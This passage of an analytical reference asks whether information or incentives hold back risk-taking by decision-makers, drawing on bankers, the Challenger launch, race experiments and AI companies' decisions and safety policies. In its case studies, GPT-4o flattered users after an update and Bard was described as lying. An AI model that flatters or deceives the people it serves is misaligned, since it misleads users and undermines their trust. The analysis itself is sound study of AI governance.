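The study is therefore evidence against the idea that these managers saw a general crash coming, but it does not show why they missed it. In the Tuck School of Business interview *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng suggests asking whether the bankers "got caught up in the hype". Two of the results fit that suggestion. Managers who sold mortgage securities had returns on their housing trades 6 percentage points lower than managers who bought them, and managers at the firms that later did worst also did worse with their own homes. If the errors were honest, there is no obvious reason for them to be larger among people with more to gain from the boom. In a preliminary version of the paper, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also found that real estate lawyers had done better than the managers, which suggests that people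 who knew the property market but did not earn their living from mortgage securities could judge it better. But people who were already optimistic may have chosen to work in sales and at the boldest firms. To rule that out, researchers would need to know what the managers believed before they took their jobs.

### What the bank chiefs lost and what they kept

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied the chief executives of 98 large American banks, who, unlike mid-level managers, set their banks' strategies. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times that year's pay. The average chief executive's shares were worth $61.5 million and had lost $31.5 million of that value by the end of 2008. The median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported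 no sales of shares during those two years. American executives have to report trades that protect them against a fall in their company's shares, and the researchers searched for such trades and found none.

Banks whose chiefs had more money at stake did worse. When a chief's holdings were one standard deviation larger (a typical difference between chiefs), the bank's share return over the crisis was about 9.6 percentage points lower. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the chiefs took risks they mistakenly expected to benefit shareholders and themselves.

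Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, reply that a loss at the end of a period does not show what someone's incentives were during it. They added up what the top five executives at each of two failed investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, had taken out since 2000, in 2009 dollars and excluding salaries.

| Top five executives together | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
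|---|---|---|
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Other holdings left after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Each bank's chief executive had lost more than $900 million on paper since the share price peaked in early 2007. Yet both executive teams finished the period far richer than they began it and did not have to return any bonuses, while shareholders who had held on throughout lost most of their money.

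Bebchuk and his co-authors agree that the executives did not expect a collapse in 2008, because they would otherwise have sold everything they could. They argue that the executives may have accepted too high a chance of a collapse at some unknown later date. Suppose a risky strategy pays an executive an extra $10 million a year in cash, and a collapse would destroy $40 million of her shares. She gains from the strategy in any year in which she puts the chance of collapse below 25%. If she puts it at 10%, continues and is unlucky, she will lose a fortune, and her records will look much like those of someone who never saw the danger. A better forecast would change her choice only if it took her above 25%. If she also had to repay five years of bonuses after a collapse, she would stop at 11%. (The amounts are invented for illustration.)

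The shareholdings thus rule out the possibility that the chiefs foresaw the crash and planned to escape it, but they do not rule out a calculated gamble on a smaller risk. Bebchuk and colleagues say they have shown an incentive to gamble, but not that it affected anyone's decisions. Their figures cover only ten people at two banks.

### How denial spreads through a group

One person's wishful thinking might not matter if colleagues corrected it. Bénabou built a model to explain why a whole group can ignore a warning that every member has seen.

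In Bénabou's model, members of a group work on a joint project and receive good or bad news about it. Each can accept bad news and stop, or ignore it and continue. Ignoring it keeps them hopeful until the project ends, but wastes their effort and adds to the damage. The choice depends on how their colleagues behave. If the colleagues will carry on regardless and do serious harm, the truth is more frightening, so each person has a stronger reason to avoid it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If the colleagues' persistence would help, as in a losing sports team, the truth is less frightening and denial does not spread.

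For example, suppose good news is 90% likely, continuing costs each person 1 in effort, and if everybody continues each gains 10 after good news or loses 10 after bad. While they wait, they value feeling hopeful about the result half as much as the result itself. The model then gives these outcomes after bad news (the numbers are this reference's, put into Bénabou's formulas):

- If each person's result depends only on their own work, all of them face the facts and stop.
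- If half of it depends on their colleagues, two patterns are stable. Either everybody faces the facts, or nobody does.
- If four-fifths of it depends on their colleagues, only denial is stable.

If failure is twice as bad, the group in the middle case becomes realistic again. But in the model, when people's outcomes depend heavily enough on one another, worse news can instead drive a realistic group into denial. A frightening forecast could therefore have either effect on an AI company whose staff hold much of their wealth in its shares.

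The model also predicts that beliefs spread mainly downwards. Workers have more reason to share their manager's illusions than the manager has to share theirs, because a deluded manager can cause a worker to lose her job, while a deluded worker does the manager little harm. On this view, a reasoning tool that convinces junior staff will achieve little while the chief executive remains in denial. People who have already committed themselves may also refuse to listen to critics, because the truth can no longer help them and only takes away hope. They would have been better off protecting critics in advance.

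Everyone in Bénabou's model sees the same news, so nobody can be following colleagues who seem to know more, as happens in ordinary herding. A real company usually contains both herding and motivated thinking. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market. He relied on case studies and official inquiries, including those into the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

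### Two readings of the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber rings should have sealed the gap. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA against launching. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then withdrew the company's objection.

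The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident stressed the pressure to launch. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and wanted to reach 24 a year by 1990. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the most senior NASA officials responsible for the launch had not heard about the engineers' objections, and thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched had they known all the facts. On this reading, Thiokol's incentive to please NASA left NASA's top officials without information they needed.

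The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the same record for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She had expected to find that managers broke safety rules to keep to the schedule, but found that they had followed the rules. Engineers first saw damage to the rings after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it and decided that the joint had enough margin, and the shuttle flew again safely. More damage followed, and each safe return made it easier to accept. By 1986, people at NASA and Thiokol regarded the damage as normal, although the original design did not allow it. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She thought that schedule pressure had mattered mainly because it shaped what people considered an acceptable risk.

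The two readings differ on whether better analysis would have changed the decision that evening. The engineers' case looked weak because one of the warmest flights had also suffered damage. Their charts did not compare the temperatures of damaged and undamaged flights. The commission later did so, and found damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 at 19°C or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Vaughan describes a culture in which people won arguments with numbers, not hunches. If she is right, that comparison might well have stopped the launch, but if the managers had already decided what they needed to hear, they would probably have found another objection.

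The managers' treatment of the evidence fits both honest error and motivated belief. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, told the commission that NASA usually made contractors prove that it was safe to fly, but this time they had to prove that it was not. Shifting the standard of proof in a convenient direction is a typical sign of motivated belief. Vaughan counters that NASA demanded hard numbers for every recommendation, so its managers treated this one like any other. Thiokol's final discussion is harder to defend, because only the managers decided, although the engineers who knew most were in the room. The least likely explanation is that the managers knew the risk and took it anyway. They had little to gain from one on-time launch, and an explosion would ruin their careers.

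### When every motive is good

A dangerous project can also go ahead because several people are free to start it and they honestly disagree. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which everyone cares only about the common good and any member can act alone. They show that if each person follows their own judgement, the group will act more often than it should, because the person with the most favourable opinion decides and is especially likely to be mistaken.

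Suppose five companies could each build a system whose true value to the world is −1. Each company's estimate of that value is right on average but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A company builds the system if its estimate is above zero, so it makes the wrong choice when its error is greater than +1.

| Who decides | Chance that somebody builds the system |
|---|---|
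| One company alone | 16% |
| Five companies, each free to go ahead | 58% |
| Five companies, by majority vote | 3% |
| Five companies, using the average of their estimates | 1% |

A single company stays out 84% of the time, but all five stay out only 42% of the time (0.84⁵). The average of five estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so it rarely exceeds zero. The companies have the same evidence and motives in every row of the table. If they shared their estimates and acted on the average, they would nearly always avoid the mistake, so the limiting factor is information.

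Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the winner's curse, a related problem in auctions. The winning bidder has usually paid more than anyone else thought the item was worth, which is a reason to suspect overpayment. Experienced bidders therefore bid less than their own estimate. A company can make the same kind of correction without seeing its rivals' figures. If each of the five went ahead only when its estimate was above about 0.83, the chance of a mistake would fall from 58% back to 16%. If the project were good, with a true value of +1, at least one company would still build it more than 98% of the time.

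*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the most direct objection, pointing out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. Many inventions and reforms began with someone who ignored everyone else's doubts. The objection is strongest where a failed attempt does limited damage and others can copy a success, and weaker where a mistake cannot be reversed.

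The calculation also assumes that the companies' errors are independent. AI companies hire from the same universities and read the same papers, so they probably share some of their mistakes. If the correlation between any two companies' errors is 0.5, the average of five estimates is wrongly positive about 10% of the time instead of 1%. Adding outsiders who think differently would then help more than adding another company. Pooling estimates helps only companies that want to know the true value. In a prisoner's dilemma, companies could agree on the average and still race.

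The curse can produce an industry led by optimists even if money has corrupted no one. In the example, the most optimistic of the five companies will on average value the project at about +0.16, although it is worth −1 and none of the five is biased. A useful test of whether the optimist's error is honest is therefore how they respond to learning what the others think. An honest optimist should move a long way towards the average, while someone with a motivated belief will find reasons why the other four don't understand.

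### Testing the leaders of AI companies

No published study of AI leaders appears comparable to the work on bankers' houses and shares. Individual cases, such as that of the Anthropic researcher who resigned before his shares vested, are mainly evidence about the people who leave. Researchers could adapt several of the tests to AI leaders, though the most obvious one works badly.

If AI killed everyone, the money from selling shares would be worthless. A company head who expects a 25% chance of extinction therefore has no more reason to sell than one who expects none. Her savings would not reveal much either, because people who expect extinction and people who expect AI to make everyone rich both have less reason to save for old age. Share sales could still show whether leaders expected a smaller disaster that would ruin the company but leave them alive to spend the money. Executives of listed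 American companies have to report their trades, so researchers could check whether they sold after bad test results that the public had not yet seen. Researchers would have to exclude sales that an executive had scheduled months earlier.

AI leaders such as Amodei openly give double-digit chances of catastrophe, so they are not simply denying the danger, as Wall Street's managers did when they behaved as if house prices would not crash. Many justify carrying on by saying that the world is safer with their company in front, and that may be the belief to test. Researchers could ask the heads of five companies, separately and confidentially, to rank all five by how safely they would handle a dangerous system. If all of them put their own company first, at least four would be wrong, and every error would favour the person making it, whereas honest errors should be more scattered. Selection could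 produce the same result, because people may join the company they already think is safest, so the researchers should also ask new employees before they start and again a year later. If the company's lead in their rankings grows with the value of their shares and the evidence about its safety has not improved, motivated belief becomes the better explanation.

A company could check how its leaders respond to evidence by requiring them to write down, before each important safety test, their estimate of the risk and how much each possible result would change it. An outside evaluator could keep the record. After a dozen tests, it would show whether good results had changed the estimates as much as the leaders had predicted and bad results had changed them less. The evaluator could also list every fault the company had accepted and compare each with the limit the company had set beforehand. A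 limit that rises each time a model exceeds it would match the pattern Vaughan found at NASA. A company might refuse to keep such a record because its rivals or a court could obtain it, so a refusal alone would be weak evidence of motivated belief.

Researchers can use calendars, minutes and lists of reviewers to study whether a company head consulted anyone who had opposed her last decision, whether she did so before or after making up her mind, and whether those people still worked there a year later. It would also help to compare decisions in which caution meant giving up a lot with ones in which it meant giving up little. A leader who is short of time will consult few critics in either case, but one who is protecting a belief will consult them when caution requires little sacrifice and avoid them when it requires a lot.

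## Looking at what happens when decision-makers get better evidence

The most direct way to find an information constraint is to run an experiment that gives some decision-makers new evidence, leaves their rewards and competitors unchanged, and compares their choices with those of people who did not get it. If the two groups choose differently, a lack of information was holding back at least some of those who got the evidence. If they don't, the decision-makers may face an incentive constraint, but they may also have disbelieved the evidence, known it already, or agreed with it and never got round to acting.

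Local government is a good place to run such experiments, because hundreds of leaders face the same choice at the same time.

### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a confederation of Brazilian municipalities that holds a convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor told those who came that such letters had raised tax compliance by about 12% in trials elsewhere, and gave them a short written summary.

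Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81% of them. About 32% of the uninvited municipalities were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about zero to 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation raised the use of reminders by only about 4 points. If the mayors who came were otherwise like the rest, about 15% of those who would not otherwise have sent reminders acted on the evidence they heard, and the other 85% did not. The 4-point and 15% figures are this reference's calculations.

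The session changed nobody's rewards. Mayors already wanted more tax revenue, and those who could not stand for re-election seemed about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, though the study was too small to detect a moderate difference. Some mayors may have responded to learning that reminder letters exist rather than to the trial results, but either way they acted on something they had not known, so this makes little difference to the diagnosis. It would matter more if the session had simply drawn their attention to tax collection, but that seems unlikely because they did not also make more use of discounts and other financial rewards for paying on time.

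The conditions were about as favourable as they could be for information to change policy. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, the mayor can order them, and a town that sends them loses nothing if its neighbours don't. Hjort and his co-authors warn that better evidence may have less effect when a policy is expensive, technically difficult or politically sensitive.

### How officials read evidence

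An official can receive evidence and still misread it. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and then showed them the result of a real study. On average, the officials revised their guesses about a third of the way towards the study's figure, but about a quarter did not change theirs at all. They accepted bad news about as readily as good news.

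*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found a bias towards good news. The study recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only about a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Each participant assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. Vivalt and Coville then showed them invented results that were two percentage points better or worse than their average guess.

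In one comparison, participants moved 17 percentage points further towards a result that was better than they had expected than towards one that was worse. But almost half of the answers overshot the new evidence or moved away from it, and when Vivalt and Coville excluded these, the difference shrank to 8 points and could have been due to chance. The Brazilian experiment could have missed a bias of that size. Neither experiment gave participants much reason to want a particular answer, so a company head with a large stake in a test result may well be more biased than these officials were.

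Participants also paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after reading six studies, a typical participant would expect a programme to be 9% more effective than the evidence justified and give a range for its effect that was 31% too narrow. The researchers in the sample were not significantly less biased than the policymakers, so asking an expert to read the evidence first may not help.

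Presenting evidence differently may help more. In a follow-up with online workers, people offered more for a result with a 99% confidence interval than for the same result with a 95% interval, which suggests that they did not understand what the intervals meant. They responded more sensibly when they saw the number of people studied. An AI reasoning tool that reports a 5% risk might therefore be more useful if it showed how many tests the estimate is based on instead of a confidence interval.

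Even people who misread evidence can act on it. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of their participants to divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. Participants who saw effects one percentage point larger gave 7 percentage points more of the money to cash transfers, while those who saw wider confidence intervals gave 8 points less. Each participant decided alone, gave up nothing to make the choice and had no colleagues who could block it.

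### Cities that did not use their own results

City departments are less free to act. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. Most tested a letter, postcard or email asking residents to do something, such as pay an overdue bill. City staff helped design each message and dealt with legal and political objections before the trial began. On average, the new messages raised the share of people who did as asked by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

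DellaVigna and his co-authors then spent a year asking every department whether it had used the new message after the trial. They got an answer for all 73.

| Trials | Share in which the city adopted the new message |
|---|---|
| All 73 | 27% |
| **Result of the trial** | |
| No improvement | 25% |
| Improvement that could be due to chance | 25% |
| Statistically significant improvement | 30% |
| **Earlier practice** | |
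| City already sent a similar message (21 trials) | 67% |
| City had sent nothing similar (52 trials) | 12% |

Whether a city adopted a message depended little on the strength of the evidence and much more on whether the city already sent messages of that kind. The gap in adoption between existing and new messages was 55 percentage points, while researchers and practitioners had predicted 11. The gap was about as large for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, as for paper letters, and it remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. These conditions were not randomly assigned, though, so departments that already wrote to residents may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not see.

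Ignorance is a poor explanation for these failures. After each trial, the Behavioural Insights Team wrote a short report and presented it to the city. Years later, 14 of the 15 staff contacts who remembered the results remembered them correctly. When a city failed to adopt a new type of message, it had usually sent nothing rather than a worse message, because somebody would have had to organise sending the message again.

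Evidence seems to have mattered a good deal when a department already had a routine for sending the message. These departments adopted the new wording after 90% of the trials that found a statistically significant improvement and 45% of those that didn't, although there were only 21 such trials in total. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session was about ten times as persuasive in municipalities that already sent reminder letters. That estimate is very imprecise, and a different model fits the data about as well.

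These cities show that an organisation can ignore good evidence even when it faces no rival or large bill. City officials who answered a follow-up survey said that making adoption a priority for senior people would help most, and rated stronger evidence and reminders as least useful. One explained that evaluation came on top of employees' regular jobs, so they neglected it unless a manager expected it of them. This is a small-scale incentive constraint, because an employee who revives a successful letter gets more work and no credit. Some departments may also have had too few staff, which is neither an information constraint nor an incentive constraint. An analyst who sees evidence fail to change a decision should check for such ordinary obstacles before concluding that leaders are knowingly taking a risk.

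### Changing the danger in a race

None of these officials was racing anyone, unlike the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. The experiment varied the danger while keeping the competition the same, yet players who knew their own risk were about as reckless when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

That is notable because the extra danger made a large difference to what they could earn. A race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points on top of smaller payments in each round, and tied players split the prize. A setback wiped out the player's earnings, and its probability was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development. The table gives each player's expected earnings from a nine-round race if both players make the same choice throughout (this reference's calculations).

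| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han also worked out which of four simple strategies would be stable. At 60%, players should open with an unsafe move. At 90%, they should open with a safe one and then copy their opponent. The difference in danger was large enough to change the best way to play, but the players did not respond to it. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

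The opponent's last move was a better predictor. If a player was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just played unsafe. Falling behind, which the paper's title mentions, had a less certain effect. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's opening move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without that control). For players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates lean slightly the other way.

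The findings about opponents and race position are exploratory, and a search through enough patterns will turn up some that are due to chance. The effect of the opponent's move is probably real, because it held up in every version of the analysis, but its size is uncertain. Each move depends on everything both players have done so far, and the analysis cannot isolate the effect of one round. To confirm the effect, another team would need to predict it in advance and test it on new players.

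Each player's choices also endangered only that player, so one who held back throughout was completely safe. In a race towards a shared catastrophe, the company head can hold back and still die because of what her rival builds. She therefore has less reason for restraint than these players had if she thinks only of herself, but more if she cares about the other people her own system might harm.

The results also don't show that people ignore danger altogether. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players seem to have chosen unsafe development more often than players in the other groups, although the difference was not significant after the opening round. People may treat 60% and 90% alike because both seem very dangerous, yet still distinguish 5% from 20%, which is the more relevant comparison for AI leaders. The experiment also cannot show that competition caused the unsafe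 choices, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group that faced the same risks alone.

These players tended to return to safe development after seeing their opponent play safe. If the effect of the opponent's move is real, they were responding to information about their rival, which is how assurance should work in a stag hunt. This suggests that a tool for verifying what competitors are doing could influence a leader who ignores a better forecast of the danger.

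### Informed players in a simulated race

Players of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising had usually thought about AI risk before, which may not be true of people who sign up for an online experiment. In the game, teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as technology companies, and compete to build AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, including four with groups from AI companies. In at least 10 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so.

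In almost every game, when a team was about to deploy its most advanced AI, the person running the game explicitly offered it the chance to wait for safety reasons, and no team accepted. Players playing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners on it as the end of the game approached. In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together. The organisers then secretly asked each team whether it would keep the agreement, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat.

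The game had no comparison group of players who knew less, so it cannot show that knowledge made no difference, and it gives weaker support than it seems to for the view that leaders know the danger and race anyway. Its design also produced much of the result. The designers built it to resemble a race and to teach people about the dangers of one, and they gave each team conditions for victory. A player who refused to deploy the technology that the whole afternoon had been leading up to would give up the win and perhaps spoil the ending, whereas the only risk in deploying it recklessly was a bad roll of the dice that decided whether the AI was safe.

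How Gruetzemacher and colleagues gathered the findings adds further doubt. The three people who ran the games had also designed them, decided the results of many moves, and later wrote down the patterns they remembered. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these sources of bias. Their memories are probably reliable on something as simple as whether any team ever waited, but less so on how often companies deceived governments or which side behaved more responsibly.

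The game is more useful for finding problems than for measuring how common they are. For example, the organisers made cheating on an agreement easier or harder depending on how much effort players had put into verification. They report that the best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on rigorous checks. Players who began negotiating near the end usually ran out of time. Real officials who start late could also run out of time, whatever they would do at the moment of deployment.

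### What carries over to AI leaders

A decision at an AI company can differ from a mayor's in how hard it is to carry out, whether rivals gain from it, and how much is at stake.

The mayors' results carry over best to decisions that require little time or money and give competitors no advantage. Suppose the company head learns that a different set of questions would catch more deceptive models and take only an extra hour to run. She has every reason to adopt it, so giving her the evidence is likely to help. But the results from the American cities suggest that whether the questions stay in use depends largely on the company's existing procedures. If the company already reviews every model before training the next one, somebody can add the questions to that review. Without such a review, the company head may agree that the questions work and find a year later that nobody has used them since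 the trial. Whoever develops a safety test could ask before starting which existing procedure it will become part of and who will run it.

Delaying a training run by two months is a different kind of decision, because it is expensive and may help a rival. The Brazilian and American studies don't show how leaders would respond to evidence when facing that decision. The race experiment comes closer, because its players competed against a rival.

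Higher stakes could make leaders either more or less responsive to evidence. A mayor who ignores a study of reminder letters loses a little tax revenue, but the head of an AI company who ignores an accurate warning may die as a result. She therefore has far more reason to listen than the mayor did, but she also has more reason to hope the warning is wrong, and more people around her will lose money if she acts on it. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger, because none of them gave participants anything comparable to lose.

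Researchers could come closer by varying the danger and the competition in the same experiment. They could ask several hundred people who advise on training runs at AI companies whether to start a particular run now or wait two months for better tests. Half would read that the risk of catastrophe is 5%, and half that it is 20%. Within each half, some would read that the main rival is about to start its own run, and the others would read that inspectors have confirmed the rival has paused.

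If the higher risk persuades many more people to wait even when the rival is about to start, lack of information is probably a constraint. If only the rival's pause makes a difference, a better forecast will not help until somebody can assure decision-makers that the rival has paused. If people wait only when the risk is high and the rival has paused, a funder would need to work on forecasts and assurance together. The answers would be hypothetical, and people may describe themselves as more cautious than they are. But if they exaggerate by about the same amount in every group, the differences between groups would still show which change mattered.

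## Testing the explanations on AI companies' decisions

Unlike the participants in these experiments, leaders of AI companies can have a trillion-dollar company to lose. Nobody assigns those stakes at random, so an analyst has to look at what changed shortly before each decision. If leaders had learned little about a danger but acted differently after a rival moved, incentives are the likelier explanation. If they acted differently after a discovery while their rewards and rivals stayed the same, information is the likelier explanation. Incentives and information often change in the same month, so it helps to compare several decisions.

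### Founding a competitor to make AI safer

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. That December, Altman, Musk and a group of researchers announced OpenAI. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

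Both men already knew the warnings about AI. Musk had pledged $10 million to safety research that January. Profit is a poor explanation too, because OpenAI began as a non-profit and Musk was giving it money. But Google had bought DeepMind, then perhaps the leading AI laboratory, in 2014, and Musk wrote in early 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

A more frightening forecast would probably have made the founders more eager to start OpenAI, because they trusted themselves more than they trusted Google, and because the saviour premium in Tan's model grows with the size of the catastrophe. Tan notes that Altman, Musk and Amodei have all justified joining the race by claiming to be more careful than their rivals.

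The founders might have acted differently if they had known how a new competitor would affect Google. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, as in the running example, and that without a new competitor Google is certain to build the first AGI, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A founder's expected value is then −2.6. Starting a laboratory with a 30% chance of winning, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it wins, raises that value as long as the competition doesn't push Google's risk above about 34%. For someone who only wants to avoid a catastrophe, starting the laboratory helps only if Google's risk stays below about 24%. (The calculations here and below are this reference's own.) The founders' dislike of a Google victory therefore made it easier to justify a race that increased the total danger.

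Nobody could have known in 2015 how Google would respond. But OpenAI's founders had reason not to look too hard for an answer that would have counted against their project, and the public emails are largely about hiring, money and control. Two years later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they had meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and feared that the control he was demanding could create one. They had begun to have the same doubts about Musk that he had about Google. The best explanation is that the founders lacked information about their rivals rather than about AI, and motivated belief probably played some part.

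### Google's change of mind about chatbots

Google did become less cautious because of OpenAI, but not until seven years later. In 2021 it announced LaMDA, a chatbot so fluent that one of its engineers concluded it was sentient, but gave the public very little access. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because mistakes would hurt its reputation more, CNBC reported. Google still announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to US and British users in March.

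Google had learned hardly anything new about the dangers in those months, and most of what it learned was bad. Bard made a mistake about a telescope in its first advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. According to Bloomberg, one employee who tested Bard called it a "pathological liar", and another asked the company not to launch it. The New York Times reported that two of the staff who reviewed AI products for risks had recommended blocking the release.

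The rewards had changed a great deal. Google's search business had earned $162 billion in 2022. In February 2023 Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to add a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Microsoft staff had warned in 2022 that such a chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. The Times quoted an email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at such a moment about things the company could fix later.

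People at Google were cautious before a rival moved and hurried afterwards, though they were much the same people with much the same evidence about the technology's faults. That is strong evidence of an incentive constraint. But Google had also learned from ChatGPT's success that millions of people would happily use a chatbot that sometimes made things up. Its managers may have concluded that they had overestimated the damage such mistakes would do to the company's reputation. They may also have known less than the reviewers. The Times reported that the head of the reviewers' team removed their recommendation from the document and played down the risks. She said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes and added risks. Even so, anyone at Google who had used a chatbot knew that it made things up.

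Microsoft did respond to new information when it had to give up little to do so. Within days of journalists publishing long and disturbing conversations with the Bing chatbot, the company limited each conversation to five exchanges but kept the product online. Most people at either company expected nothing worse than embarrassment or misinformation, so the episode doesn't show that the same leaders would release something they thought might kill people.

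### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published an account of the mistake that week.

According to that account, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. Because OpenAI's release tests didn't include one for flattery, it had to weigh the good results against the concerns of a few testers. It released the model, and later described this decision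 as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's release of the flattering model looks more like the result of an information constraint than the release of Bard does. No competitor forced OpenAI to launch that week, and a delay would have done little harm. Once the company understood what the model was doing, it reversed the decision within days, even though users had rated the model well. A test for flattery would probably have stopped the release. OpenAI promised to add one and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

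Public ridicule had also given OpenAI more reason to drop the model, so the reversal doesn't show how much knowledge alone mattered. And OpenAI's incentives may explain why it had measured whether people liked the model but not whether it flattered them. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users of the new version had been more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day, which would help any company that earns money from subscriptions. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI wanting a flattering model. The company had good ways to measure what made it money but poor ways to detect this kind of harm. A funder who paid for a better test would have helped, but only if OpenAI kept using it.

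### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies also describe their incentives in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets out which safeguards a model needs once it has dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

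This reasoning resembles the cancellation in Tan's model, because a danger that will exist anyway gives OpenAI less reason to hold back. The last condition limits the damage. If every company had the same clause, two of them could not keep undercutting each other, since neither may go below the rival it is responding to. But one careless company without such a clause could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. A tool that checked rivals' safeguards could therefore matter, because it could show whether OpenAI was entitled to relax its own.

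Anthropic's policy has moved in the same direction. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if safety measures could not keep up with the models, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. In the 2024 version, it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. TIME reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were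 "blazing ahead".

Between 2023 and 2026 Anthropic learned a great deal about the dangers of its models, yet it weakened its promise. This is hard to explain if ignorance was the main obstacle to restraint. Another reason Anthropic gave was the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Better tests might have made the old promise easier to keep, but they would not have dealt with Kaplan's objection.

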